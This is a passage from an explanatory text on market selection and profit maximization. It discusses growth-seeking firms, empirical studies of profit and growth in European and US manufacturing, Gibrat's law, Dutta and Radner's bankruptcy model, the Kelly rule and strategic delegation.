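Ash could hold its share by reinvesting about 63% of its profit. If it reinvested between 53% and 63%, it would lose share while the average margin rose, because Birch would also take customers from Cedar, whose margin is lower than Birch's. So a profitable leader's loss of share is not enough to show that selection is lowering the market's average margin.

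### Fast-growing and mature markets

The figures in the table hold only if demand grows fast enough to keep margins constant. If demand grows more slowly, capacity grows faster than sales, the price falls, and every firm's margin shrinks by about the same amount. A lower price did not affect market shares when all firms had the same k, but it does when k differs, because a one-point fall in margin reduces Ash's growth by 0.4 points and Cedar's by a full point.

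If demand stops growing, margins must fall by about 7.7 points to bring average growth to zero. Ash still earns 2.3% and grows by 0.9% a year. Birch earns 0.3% and grows by slightly less than that, while Cedar's losses shrink its capital by 2.7% a year. Ash now gains market share fastest, although it was losing share when the market was growing.

A general rule follows from Metcalfe's growth equation. To keep up with a market that grows at rate G, firm i needs a price of:

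cᵢ + G/kᵢ

The market price always lies between the highest and lowest of these required prices, so the firm with the lowest keeps gaining share until it has the whole market. Only cost matters when G is zero, but a low reinvestment rate becomes a serious handicap when G is large. With the numbers in the table, Ash wins in the long run if demand grows by less than about 1.44% a year, and Birch wins if demand grows faster. Cedar would beat Birch only if demand grew by more than 27% a year.

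In the earlier example based on Blume and Easley's model, the growth-seeking firm won even with a fixed set of customers, because the maximizer's owner took out a share of all revenue. Ash's owners instead take a share of profit, so their payout shrinks along with the margin. Whether a growth-seeking firm wins in a mature market depends partly on whether its rivals cut their payouts when margins fall.

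### When selection acts on several traits

Firms differ in many traits at once, and traits that tend to occur together become more or less common together. In *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014) use a method from biology to separate the effects of these traits. They estimate how growth varies with one trait while holding the others fixed, then add the indirect effects that come from correlations between traits.

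For Ash, Birch and Cedar, one more point of margin goes with about 1.09 more points of growth at a given reinvestment rate. This direct effect would raise the average margin by 0.040 points a year. But the high-margin firm here reinvests least, and that correlation lowers the average by 0.050 points. The market does reward profitability, yet average profitability falls. (With only three firms the estimates fit perfectly, so this is an illustration of the method and no evidence about real markets.)

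Holm and colleagues also simulated markets of 100 firms with three traits, A, B and C. Firms grew fastest when A was zero and more slowly the further it was from zero. More of B or C always meant faster growth. They then raised the correlation between A and C in steps from 0.1 to 0.9 and ran each case 100 times. At high correlations, the average of A moved away from its best value, because firms with high A also tended to have high C. Even in runs without built-in correlation, chance patterns among the 100 firms occasionally had a similar effect.

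Similarly, if expansionist managers happened to run firms with better technology, growth-seeking would spread even if it slowed those firms' growth. An observer who saw only the rising average would wrongly conclude that the market rewards growth-seeking.

Other markets can also weaken the link between profit and growth. Holm and colleagues note that a growing firm may have to offer higher wages to attract workers, which raises its costs. Cantner and colleagues simulated firms with long-term partners, where each supplier's output depended on the sales of the firm it supplied. An inefficient supplier could gain share in its own market because its customer was efficient. Their model assumes that switching partners is costly, and the effect would be weaker where switching is easy.

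### Change inside firms and entry

Suppose Ash raises its margin from 10% to 10.5% during the year. The market's average margin then rises by about 0.24 percentage points, although selection still lowers it by 0.01. Change inside firms can also undo the effects of selection. If Birch's managers raised the payout once they had most of the market, growth-seeking would disappear even though selection had favored it. This is the heredity problem that Alchian's critics raised.

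Selection can also occur without changing the average. In the running example, a firm that made 45,000 units would earn the same profit as the overproducing firm, which makes 75,000, and less than the profit maximizer, which makes 60,000. If firms of each kind start with equal capital and reinvest 40% of profit, the maximizers gain market share from both other kinds. Average output stays at 60,000 while the spread narrows. Andersen and Holm call this stabilizing selection and recommend tracking the variance of a trait as well as its mean.

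Entry requires a separate term because a new firm has no earlier market share to compare with. Metcalfe and Ramlogan multiply the entrants' share of output by the difference between the entrants' average and the continuing firms' average. If a new firm with a 2% margin took 5% of the market from Ash, Birch and Cedar, the average margin would fall by about 0.32 percentage points, roughly thirty times the effect of selection among the three.

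Metcalfe and Ramlogan also show that the split between selection and internal change depends on the method used to calculate it. Suppose two firms each make 100 units, one with 100 hours of labor and the other with 400, and the less efficient firm then cuts its hours to 200. No customers have moved, so an economist who uses shares of output attributes the whole improvement to change inside that firm. But the efficient firm's share of employment has risen from 20% to 33%, so an economist who uses shares of employment attributes three-eighths of the rise in output per hour to selection. Metcalfe and Ramlogan report that two methods applied to the same Canadian factories attributed about 30% and about 70% of productivity growth to change within firms.

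### Selection that never finishes

Katsuhito Iwai built a model of selection with continuing innovation more than a decade before Metcalfe's 1994 paper. In Iwai's model, efficient firms grow faster, their rivals imitate them, and new technologies keep arriving. *Schumpeterian Dynamics II. Technological Progress, Firm Growth and 'Economic Selection'* drew on Alchian and Winter, and its title refers to Joseph Schumpeter, who described capitalism as a process in which innovators displace established firms.

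Growth and imitation push an industry toward its best technology, but innovation keeps improving on that technology. *Schumpeterian Dynamics* (Iwai 1998) concludes that the industry settles into a lasting spread of better and worse technologies. Some firms therefore keep earning above-normal profits indefinitely, a result that *Towards a Disequilibrium Theory of Long-run Profits* (Iwai 1998) extends to a series of related models. Enke's argument that only near-optimal firms survive is much weaker in such an industry.

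Fisher's principle gives a rough estimate of how widely firms' costs could vary. Suppose innovators, each starting with a tiny market share, lower the best available cost by one cent a year, while existing firms' costs never change. For average cost to fall equally fast, k × Var(c) must equal one cent a year. If k is 0.01, the variance must be 1, so costs typically differ from the average by about a dollar.

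A firm that reinvests heavily but never improves its technology could gain share in this market for decades. Suppose its propensity to expand is 0.02 and the price falls by one cent a year along with average cost. Its growth rate then falls by 0.02 percentage points a year. If the firm initially grows one percentage point faster than the market, it will gain share for 50 years before its share begins to shrink.

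## Whether more profitable firms grow faster in practice

Friedman, Winter and Metcalfe assumed that profit leads to growth. Economists can now check this against the yearly accounts of tens of thousands of firms. More productive firms do earn more, but firms that earn more grow only slightly faster than others, if at all.

### Profit and growth in France and Italy

Coad (2007), in *Testing the principle of 'growth of the fitter'*, followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002 to see whether profits predicted later growth. Profit and growth can move together without selection, because growth may raise profit or a lasting advantage, such as a good location, may raise both. To isolate the effect of past profits, Coad used system GMM, a statistical method that relies on each firm's earlier figures. In the working-paper version, higher past profits led to faster growth of sales and employment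 but slower growth of value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, describe Coad as finding no robust association between profitability and later growth.

Their own study covered manufacturers with at least 20 employees, in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. They measured profitability as the share of sales left after paying for materials and labor, and growth as the yearly change in sales, adjusted for inflation. They compared firms within narrow industries, such as footwear or machine tools, so that the firms plausibly competed with one another.

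Bottazzi and colleagues split the selection argument into two links, from productivity to profit and from profit to growth. The first link was strong. Value added per worker accounted for about 35% of the variation in profitability in the average Italian industry and 42% in the average French one. But when they grouped the firms in an industry by profitability, growth showed no clear trend across the groups in either country.

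Firms did grow faster in years when their margins were above their own usual level. When an Italian machine-tool maker's margin was 10 percentage points above its usual level, its sales grew about 6.5 points faster that year. For French machine-tool makers, the figure was about 11 points. But profitability accounted for only about 5% of the variation in growth in most industries.

Comparing different firms tests selection better than comparing one firm's good and bad years. A firm may grow faster in its good years only because strong demand raises both its sales and its margin. Market share moves toward profitable firms, as in the replicator equation, only if firms with lasting high margins outgrow the rest, and the flat line is little evidence that they do. When Bottazzi and colleagues averaged each firm's figures over four or five years to smooth out short swings, the relationship between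 profitability and growth turned negative in some industries, including Italian dairies and drinks makers.

### Productivity levels and productivity changes

Comparing each firm only with itself ignores lasting differences in productivity between firms. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) corrected for this in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* by adding each firm's average productivity to the analysis. They studied 36,144 manufacturers in four countries between 2000 and 2007. The percentages in the table are for the median industry in each country.

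| | France | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,371 | 7,296 | 10,428 | 3,049 |
| Variation in sales growth that productivity accounts for | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| Variation that productivity and other lasting differences between firms account for | 41% | 65% | 40% | 52% |
| Industry productivity growth due to shifts in employment between firms | 10% | −1% | 6% | 9% |

Productivity matters more in this study than in the earlier one, but almost all of its effect comes from changes in it. Sales growth was about 0.2 percentage points higher for each 1% of extra productivity this year, and about 0.2 points lower for each 1% of extra productivity last year. A firm that becomes 10% more productive therefore grows about two points faster that year, but gains almost no further growth from staying 10% more productive than its rivals for the next decade.

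Even the effect of changes in productivity may be overstated. Dosi and colleagues measured productivity as value added per employee, so a firm that fills a large order with the same staff shows higher productivity and higher sales at once, even if the first did not cause the second. They acknowledge that reverse causation and omitted influences would most likely exaggerate the role of productivity. They did not find stronger selection in the US and Britain than in France and Germany, although they had expected it because US and British markets are freer. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

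Value added also depends on the prices a firm charges, which further weakens it as a measure of efficiency. In the running example, the overproducing firm makes each unit for $7.60 on average, counting fixed costs, while the original firm spends $8. But the overproducing firm charges $9 instead of $10, so its margin is lower, at 15.6% of sales against 20%. A researcher with only dollar figures could easily rank the overproducing firm as the less efficient of the two.

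In a 2008 study, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson distinguished physical productivity, meaning output per unit of input, from the ability to charge more. According to Bottazzi and colleagues, they found that the two seem to move in opposite directions. A market that selects for profit may therefore favor a firm with high prices over one with low costs. Growth-seeking firms that cut prices to gain volume can be physically efficient and still report low profits.

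### Why a profitable firm might not expand

Ash, the most profitable of the three firms in the earlier example, lost market share because it paid out most of its profit. A researcher with two censuses of an industry could use the method of Holm and colleagues to detect such cases in real data. If the estimated effect of profitability changes a lot when the researcher holds reinvestment fixed, the profitable firms must differ from the others in how much they reinvest.

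In the example with Ash, Birch and Cedar, a regression on margin alone would show growth falling by about 0.29 points for each extra point of margin, even though a higher margin directly raises growth. Bottazzi and colleagues deliberately used one explanatory variable at a time, so their flat line could result from two effects that cancel out. The effects would cancel only if high-margin firms reinvested a smaller share of their profit, and figures on sales, staff and costs cannot show whether they do.

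The method can separate only measured influences. Firms also differ in product quality and compete for workers and capital as well as customers, so a study that records margins and reinvestment could still miss an important influence. A straight-line regression would also miss stabilizing selection, so Holm and colleagues add a term for each firm's squared distance from the average. Dosi and colleagues looked for a curved relationship between productivity and growth and found none.

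A profitable firm may also have stopped growing because it has reached its most profitable size. *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* presents a model in which firms with different costs choose how much to produce, knowing that extra output lowers the price. A low-cost firm becomes larger than its rivals but stops growing when more output would reduce its profit. Early on, low-cost firms grow quickly toward that size while high-cost firms close. Once the industry has settled, firms change size only because of small random changes in cost, so growth looks like pure chance even though low-cost firms have already gained most of the market through selection.

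This explanation could reconcile the flat line with effective selection in old industries such as textiles. It would also mean that researchers should look for selection in firms' sizes, or in young industries, rather than in yearly growth. But it assumes that firms limit output to protect their profit. A growth-seeking firm would not, and in a settled industry it could keep gaining share after its more profitable rivals had stopped.

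### The role of chance

Robert Gibrat, who studied French manufacturing in 1931, proposed that a firm's percentage growth in any period is random and does not depend on its size. This proposal, known as *Gibrat's law*, implies that chance alone can produce very large firms. Suppose annual growth rates have a standard deviation of 20% across firms, roughly what Dosi and colleagues found in France, and each year's luck is independent of the last. After 25 years, a firm whose cumulative growth was one standard deviation above average would be about 2.7 times the size of the typical firm through luck alone. Its size, like the survival of Alchian's coin tossers, would be little evidence that its policies were wise.

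Researchers usually treat the law as a first approximation. *The Size and Growth of Firms* (Singh and Whittington, 1975) examined 1,955 companies that stayed listed on a British stock exchange from 1948 to 1960. The net assets of the smallest companies grew by an average of 6.1% a year and those of the largest by 8.4%, whereas the law predicts equal rates. Growth-seeking could explain the gap, because, as Singh and Whittington note, salaried managers are more likely than owners to control large firms and may care more about growth. But the gap is modest, and the data leave out companies that failed or were taken over. *Corporate Growth and Industrial Dynamics* (Bottazzi, Coad and colleagues, 2011) found that growth was almost independent of size in a more recent sample of 10,000 French manufacturers.

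Growth also persists much less than profitability. In the French and Italian data from 2010, the coefficient relating a firm's profitability in one year to its profitability in the next was 0.94 in Italy and 0.97 in France, where 1 would mean that differences between firms carry over in full. For growth, the coefficient was 0.19 in Italy and 0.17 in France, and the 2011 study of French firms estimated a slightly negative one. Coad (2006), in *A Closer Look at Serial Growth Rate Correlation*, found that larger French firms tended to follow a year of high growth with another, while small firms tended to follow one with slower growth. Small firms with an extreme year of growth were especially unlikely to repeat it.

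These figures help explain why profit predicts growth so poorly. A firm's profitability barely changes from year to year, so it cannot account for growth that changes all the time. The figures also count against the view that many firms successfully pursue growth as a lasting policy. Such firms should grow quickly year after year, which is uncommon, at least among small firms.

### Does growth come before profit?

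If higher profit leads firms to grow, profit should rise first. *Growth processes of Italian manufacturing firms* (Coad, Rao and Tamagni) found the reverse order in data for 1989 to 1997. Firms first hired more people, then sold more, and then made more profit. A rise in profit had little effect on later hiring or sales. *Exploring the processes of firm growth* (Coad, 2010) reported the same sequence among French manufacturers.

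This does not prove that firms should grow first and let profit follow, because the studies measure the amount of profit in money, and a firm that doubles its sales at an unchanged margin doubles its profit. In the running example, the firm that funded a weak project also earned more profit the next year, although its owners would have earned a better return elsewhere. The main Italian analysis also excludes firms without a positive profit, because it uses logarithms, so it would omit a growth-seeking firm whose expansion led to a loss.

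In a 2009 study of small and medium-sized firms, Per Davidsson, Paul Steffens and Jason Fitzsimmons compared profitable firms that grew slowly with fast-growing firms that made little profit. The profitable firms were more likely to end up with both high profit and fast growth, while the fast-growing firms were more likely to end up with low profit and slow growth.

Both sets of results can be correct. Extra sales usually add to a firm's total profit, but a firm that grows on thin margins may still have thin margins when it is larger. The 2009 result could also arise without profit affecting growth, because profitability tends to last longer than fast growth. A profitable firm is likely to stay profitable, so it needs only one good year of growth to be both profitable and fast-growing, while a fast-growing firm with thin margins will probably slow down before its margins improve.

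How well a firm turns growth into profit also seems to depend on its age. Coad, Segarra and Teruel found that among Spanish manufacturers between 1998 and 2006, older firms were better at converting higher sales into later growth of profits and productivity. Expanding in the hope of becoming profitable later is therefore riskier for a young firm than for an established one.

### Removing bad firms or improving them

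Firms in competitive markets might make better decisions because the worst firms have closed, or because the threat of losing business makes managers pay attention. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) could separate these explanations because it followed the same firms, 4,170 US dealerships of one car manufacturer, from 2017 to 2019. Each year, a dealer could pay $20,000 to join a program that gave bonuses for meeting sales targets, or $40,000 for a contract with higher bonuses.

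The researchers calculated what each dealer would have earned under the options it had turned down, assuming the same sales. In 20% of cases, another option would have earned the dealer more, by an average of $18,453 a year. Some of these choices were bad luck, since dealers couldn't know the next year's sales, but they could have foreseen many of the shortfalls from past sales. In 2018 and 2019, the expensive contract doubled both the fee and the bonuses of the cheap one. A dealer that expected to gain anything from the cheap contract would therefore have expected to gain twice as much from the expensive one, so only a wish to limit risk could justify choosing the cheap one.

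Dealers facing more competition made fewer mistakes. A one-standard-deviation increase in competition lowered the mistake rate by 8 to 20% of its average level, depending on the measure of competition. The same dealer also made fewer mistakes when competition around it increased. The researchers' model predicts a mistake rate of 34% under monopoly and 16% under perfect competition, so even perfect competition would leave about half of the mistakes.

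Closures could not explain the improvement. Huffman and colleagues found largely the same effect of competition when they looked only at dealers that stayed open for all three years. They point out that three years is a short time for closures to matter, and selection might do more over a longer period. Newly founded dealers made mistakes 33% of the time, against 20% for established ones, and either learning or the earlier failure of bad dealers could explain the gap. Matthew Backus studied ready-mix concrete plants in a 2020 paper and likewise traced the higher productivity of competitive markets mainly to better performance within plants.

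The result does not carry over easily to growth-seeking firms. A dealer that picks the wrong contract loses money by accident and has reason to correct the mistake once it notices, whereas a manager who accepts a lower profit to gain market share does so on purpose. Closer attention might make that manager better at gaining market share without changing the goal. If competition works mainly by improving the firms that survive, it is better at correcting mistakes than at changing the goals of firms that pursue something other than profit.

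### Selection in recessions

Klein (2007), in *Economic Darwinism During Recessions*, describes a dispute over whether recession sped up selection in Japan, as might be expected when weak firms have less margin for error. Kiyohiko Nishimura and colleagues tracked firms there from 1994 to 1998 and concluded that natural selection had malfunctioned. They found that during the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997, efficient firms closed while inefficient ones survived. The pattern was concentrated among new firms and contributed substantially to a fall in economy-wide productivity.

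Tae Okada and Charles Yuji Horioka replied that selection had continued but changed direction. They interpreted the evidence as showing that the most and least efficient firms did well while those in the middle suffered, and they attributed this to unusual behavior by banks. Both accounts agree that survival in a crisis can depend on access to credit. This matters for growth-seeking firms because a firm with a patient bank may outlast a better-run rival without one.

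Klein also accepts that closing does not always mean a firm has failed. If its buildings and staff would earn more in another business, its owners may sensibly shut it while a rival with no better options carries on. Measuring success by survival would then rank the rival higher, even though it stayed open only for lack of a better alternative.

### How long selection takes

Selection can matter even when profitability explains little of the variation in growth, because luck tends to average out while a steady advantage accumulates. If growth varies by 20% a year, as above, and profitability accounts for 5% of this variation, a firm whose profitability is one standard deviation above the average grows about 4.5 percentage points a year faster than an average rival. The table shows the chance that the more profitable firm has grown more than the rival after different lengths of time, assuming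 its advantage lasts. The bottom row assumes that lasting differences in profitability account for only 0.5% of the variation, which is closer to the nearly flat line that Bottazzi and colleagues found across firms.

| Variation in growth due to profitability | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 70% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 52% | 56% | 64% |

Even the stronger effect takes decades to produce a reliable result, and few firms keep the same products, managers and policies for that long. With the weaker effect, the more profitable firm still loses more than a third of the time after 50 years. Studies that cover 7 to 16 years could easily miss an advantage of this size.

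Competition probably drives out new firms more often than established ones, but these studies largely exclude new firms. Bottazzi and colleagues cite evidence from several countries that about half of new firms close within five years. Competition for customers appears too weak to drive out an established manufacturer that makes money but gives up a few percentage points of profit margin to grow, at least within the career of the manager who chose that policy.

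## Bankruptcy risk and the survival of cautious firms

A firm that makes money in an average year can still go bankrupt after several bad ones. A cash reserve reduces this danger, but owners cannot spend money that stays in the firm. Dutta and Radner (1999) modeled this conflict in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. They concluded that profit-maximizing firms are certain to fail eventually, while more cautious firms may last forever.

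### A firm with random earnings

In the simplest version of the model, a firm starts with capital y, which is mostly cash. Its yearly earnings are random, with mean m and variance s, and are independent from year to year. Earnings add to the firm's capital and payouts to owners reduce it. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero.

Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all payouts, discounted at the market rate of interest. They considered using discounted earnings instead, but a firm that maximized those would never pay its owners anything, because each payout brings failure closer and adds nothing to earnings.

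For example, a firm might have $10 million in cash and earn an average of $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million. In millions of dollars, y = 10, m = 1 and s = 4. The firm loses money in about three years out of ten.

Suppose it pays its owners a fixed amount, d, every year. If d is at least as large as m, the firm will certainly fail at some point. If d is smaller, the chance that it ever fails is:

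exp(−2(m − d)y / s)

With d = 0.5, the firm's chance of ever failing is about 8%. The formula is exponential because a firm that loses $10 million must first lose $5 million and then another $5 million. The chance is 29% each time, and 29% of 29% is about 8%. If the firm started with $20 million, its chance of ever failing would be 0.7%. The firm's capital grows by $500,000 a year on average, so if it survives the early years, its reserve will probably be too large for any likely run of losses to exhaust.

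### Why the profit maximizer always fails

A dollar kept in a firm close to bankruptcy is worth more than a dollar to the owners, because it may prevent a bankruptcy that would end all later payouts. Each additional dollar adds less protection as the firm's capital grows, until, at a level b*, one more dollar in the firm is worth only a dollar to the owners. The profit-maximizing firm pays out nothing while its capital is below b* and immediately pays out anything above it.

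To find b*, let r be the interest rate, and let θ and −λ be the positive and negative solutions of (s/2)x² + mx − r = 0. Then:

b* = 2 ln(λ/θ) / (λ + θ)

At an interest rate of 5%, the example firm's b* is about $8.4 million, so the firm pays out $1.6 million on the first day and never holds more than $8.4 million again.

This limit makes failure certain. Each time the firm's capital falls from b*, there is some chance that losses will continue until nothing is left. The firm cannot reduce that chance by building a larger reserve, so it faces the same risk every time. If that risk were 1%, the firm would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 such episodes and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 1,000. Dutta and Radner also prove that the average time to failure is finite. Their formula gives about 121 years for the example firm.

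The result still holds if the firm can choose how much risk to take. Near bankruptcy, a profit maximizer picks the project with the highest ratio of mean earnings to variance, just as a firm that cared only about survival would. At b*, it picks the project with the highest mean earnings, however risky. The proof requires decreasing returns, meaning that an extra dollar of capital must add less to yearly earnings than the interest it could earn elsewhere. Otherwise the owners might never want to take their money out.

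### How cautious firms raise money

One might expect investors to refuse money to any firm that does not maximize profit. The table shows the model's results for firms that each raise $10 million and have the same earnings as the example firm, again at 5% interest.

| Payout policy | Chance of ever failing | Present value of payouts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million a year | 8% | $9.6 million |
| $0.6 million a year | 14% | $11.3 million |
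| $0.8 million a year | 37% | $14.2 million |
| Everything above b* | 100% | $21.6 million |

The firm that pays investors $0.5 million a year is too cautious to raise money, because they would put in $10 million and get back payouts worth $9.6 million. A firm that pays $0.6 million a year offers payouts worth more than investors put in and has an 86% chance of never failing. But it is worth only about half as much as the profit maximizer, so it can raise money only if investors cannot put all their funds into better investments.

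In Dutta and Radner's model of the capital market, firms differ in how much value they could produce per dollar invested. Investors have more money than the best firms can use, so they also fund weaker ones. The weakest funded firm sets the return that every other firm must offer, and stronger firms can meet it without maximizing profit. Suppose investors require payouts worth $1.40 per dollar invested, so an entrepreneur who raises $10 million must offer payouts worth $14 million. An entrepreneur who maximizes profit can produce $21.6 million in value and keep the remaining $7.6 million. One who cares more about the firm's survival can take no income, pay investors $0.8 million a year, and have a 63% chance of running a firm that never fails.

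Dutta and Radner prove the point with a more elaborate example. Their entrepreneur pays investors exactly what a profit-maximizing firm offering the market return would pay them, but leaves the entrepreneur's share in the business. If bad luck would have bankrupted the profit maximizer, this firm may still have cash. From then on, it pays out a fixed amount that is less than its mean earnings.

This freedom disappears if competitors can copy the best business instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only profit-maximizing copies. Dutta and Radner argue that any delay in copying leaves some firms able to be cautious. Even so, the larger reserve comes out of the entrepreneur's potential income, so the argument depends on entrepreneurs being willing to give up income to keep a firm alive.

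Such people may be common. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) gave laboratory subjects almost the same problem. Each subject had a cash account whose balance changed randomly, and set a limit above which any cash was paid out to them. An account that ran out of cash was bankrupt. Rounds ended at random, and subjects lost any cash still in their accounts. The limit that maximized expected earnings was 7, but when survival and profit conflicted sharply, subjects kept choosing higher limits.

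Ordinary dislike of risk cannot explain this. Oprea points out in the paper's supplement that subjects put their earnings at risk by leaving cash in the account, so a very risk-averse subject would have withdrawn everything at the start. The subjects seem to have valued the account's survival for its own sake, even though they were paid only for withdrawals.

### When new firms keep arriving

Dutta and Radner next let identical groups of new firms enter at regular intervals. The number of profit maximizers levels off because failures eventually balance new arrivals, but the number of cautious firms keeps growing because some of those in each group never fail. The proportion of profit maximizers among the survivors therefore tends to zero.

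If 100 profit maximizers like the example firm enter each year and last 121 years on average, their number settles at about 12,100. Suppose ten cautious firms, each paying out $0.6 million a year, also enter annually. On average, between eight and nine of every ten will never fail, so cautious firms will outnumber profit maximizers after about 1,400 years.

This calculation requires a market with room for an unlimited number of firms, none of which takes customers from another. Dutta and Radner reported that in their preliminary work on competition for customers, profit maximizers were neither certain to outlast other firms nor certain to fail. Their main result is therefore about access to money and the risk of bankruptcy, and it doesn't establish what happens when firms compete in a limited market.

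### How much depends on the assumptions

Refinancing could save many of the profit maximizers. The example firm runs out of cash only through bad luck, and its prospects are as good as ever. Investors who put in $8.4 million would own a firm whose future payouts are worth $20 million. They would gain from a rescue unless legal and other costs exceeded $11.6 million, which is more than eleven years of the firm's average earnings.

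Dutta and Radner reply that each rescue may cost more than the last, until the owners prefer to sell the firm's assets. They add that investors who cannot tell bad luck from bad management may do well to dismiss an entrepreneur once losses reach a certain level. This explains well why young firms fail, but it is less convincing for an established firm with a long record of profits. Takeovers could also limit the result by removing cautious firms, since a large pile of cash may attract a buyer who wants to pay it out.

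How long selection takes depends heavily on the volatility of earnings and the interest rate. The example firm has about a two-thirds chance of lasting 50 years if it maximizes profit, so it would be hard to tell within one manager's career whether it was cautious. If the standard deviation of its earnings were $4 million instead of $2 million, it would keep a larger reserve of about $14.4 million but last only 26 years on average. At an interest rate of 2%, the original firm would keep $12.2 million and last almost 900 years on average. Patient owners, who did well when firms grew from retained earnings, can therefore maximize profit and still run a very durable firm.

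The result also depends on counting firms. A profit maximizer like the one in the example pays its owners an average of about $131 million before it fails. If the owners used some of this money to start similar firms, profit maximization could spread even though each firm eventually failed. Dutta and Radner rule this out by assuming that the supply of money for new firms is the same at every date.

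*Survival and the art of profit maximization* (Dutta and Sundaram, 2001) uses a related model to compare two groups' shares of population and wealth. Members of the groups meet at random and may go bankrupt as a result. One group maximizes the expected profit from each meeting, and the other maximizes its chance of surviving it. The survival maximizers always make up more than half of the population in the long run, and their share can approach 100%. But the profit maximizers hold at least half of the wealth, and their share of it can also approach 100%.

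### Saving for safety and investing for growth

A firm that survives by saving is not maximizing growth. The cautious firm in the example earns $1 million in an average year whether it has $10 million in cash or $60 million, and its output and market share do not grow with its bank balance. A growth-seeking firm would spend the reserve on new capacity and lose some of its protection against bad years.

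The best-known rule for maximizing growth under risk comes from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how a gambler with useful information could make money grow as fast as possible. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each bet and wins or loses the amount staked. If the gambler always bets a share f of the money available, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many bets, the growth rate settles at:

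0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 0.2. In general, the *Kelly rule* for an even-money bet with a winning chance p above one-half is to stake a share 2p − 1 of one's wealth. The rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, whereas a gambler maximizing expected profit would stake everything.

| Share of money staked | Expected profit per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
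| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin at the first loss |

The gambler who stakes half their money on each bet loses money over time, even though every bet is favorable. After three wins and two losses, $100 becomes about $84, because a 50% gain doesn't make up for a 50% loss. Expected profit stays high only because a few extremely lucky gamblers become very rich.

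Too much caution is also a handicap. The gambler who stakes 10% is safer than the one who stakes 20%, but ends up with a negligible share of their combined wealth. In Dutta and Radner's model, by contrast, a larger reserve always improves a firm's chance of survival. The results differ mainly because Dutta and Radner assume decreasing returns. The Kelly rule is a better guide for a firm that can keep investing more at the same return, while their model is a better guide for one that has run out of good ways to expand. Like the gambler who stakes half, a firm that borrows or spends most of its cash on one risky expansion may shrink because it tried to grow too fast.

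### Investors who set one another's odds

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds. In 1992, Blume and Easley extended the analysis to markets, where the odds depend on what everyone else does. In their model, investors buy assets that pay off in different future conditions, and their demand sets the prices. Wealth moves toward the investor whose share of it has the highest expected growth rate. That rate is highest for an investor who saves at least as much as anyone else and divides the savings among the assets according to the true probabilities of the different conditions. If only one investor does this, that investor eventually owns all the wealth.

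Suppose demand for a product is high in 60% of years and low in the rest. One asset pays off only when demand is high, and another only when it is low. An accurate investor puts 60% of savings into the asset for high demand, and an optimist puts in 70%. If they save at the same rate, the accurate investor's wealth grows about 2.3% a year relative to the optimist's. Starting from equal wealth, the accurate investor would typically have about 90% of the total after 100 years. Someone who put everything into the asset with the highest expected profit would lose it all the first time the other asset paid off.

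A high savings rate can make up for poor judgment here too. If the optimist saves 98% of wealth each year and the accurate investor saves 95%, the optimist gains about 3.1% a year from saving more and loses only 2.3% from poor judgment. Blume and Easley found that even fully rational investors can lose out to irrational ones if the choices that best suit the rational investors do not make their wealth grow fastest.

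Later work weakened the case for the logarithmic rule. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain that attitudes to risk do not affect long-run survival if investors can bet on every possible event and total income stays within fixed limits. Survival then depends on patience and accurate beliefs. This result does not apply to an investor who cares only about expected profit, because it assumes that everyone dislikes risk to some degree. Attitudes to risk can also affect survival when the economy grows without limit.

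### Survival through different mistakes

In Dutta and Radner's model, each firm fails through its own bad luck. If a single event can hit many firms at once, the choice that is safest for each firm may be dangerous for all of them together. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle 2015) illustrates this with a choice between a sound ferry and a leaking one. All the rational passengers board the sound ferry, while some irrational passengers board each. If the sound ferry sinks and the leaking one doesn't, only irrational passengers survive.

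In Kuhle's model, firms repeatedly choose between two technologies, and those that choose the wrong one fail. If technology A is right 90% of the time, rational firms always choose it, so they all fail together the first time B is right. They have only a 35% chance of lasting ten rounds. Firms that choose at random do worse individually, but some of them survive every round.

This conclusion depends on an unlimited supply of firms. If 1,000 firms choose A or B by tossing a coin, about half fail in each round, and after ten rounds only about one is left. Blume and Easley make the same objection to a similar claim about investors with mistaken beliefs. In any finite population, a group cannot thrive if the wealth share of every member tends to zero.

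Kuhle's argument is stronger if the survivors expand to replace the firms that failed. In that case, a group whose members choose A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time grows fastest in the long run, because it spreads its bets much as Blume and Easley's accurate investor spreads savings. A single firm could get the same protection by dividing its capital between the two technologies, if it were able to use both. The argument also does not favor growth-seeking as such, because growth-seeking firms that all expand in the same boom could fail together in the slump that follows.

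## Aggressive objectives that rivals can observe

The rivals considered so far react to a firm's prices and output but not to its goals. In a market with only a few sellers, a firm's goals can also affect what its rivals do. If rivals know that a firm values output for its own sake, they can expect it to produce a lot and may do best to produce less themselves. The firm can then earn more profit than if it had tried to maximize profit.

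In *strategic delegation*, an owner who wants profit deliberately uses this effect by giving a manager some other objective, so that rivals see it and change their own behavior. The idea that committing to a decision rule can be advantageous goes back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in 1960.

### A bonus for output

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price minus the unit cost equals 12 minus their total output. If they produce x₁ and x₂, firm 1's profit is:

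(12 − x₁ − x₂) × x₁

The firms choose their outputs at the same time. For any x₂, firm 1's profit is highest at x₁ = (12 − x₂)/2, so a profit maximizer produces half a unit less for each extra unit it expects from its rival. Two profit maximizers each produce 4 units and earn a profit of 4 × 4 = 16.

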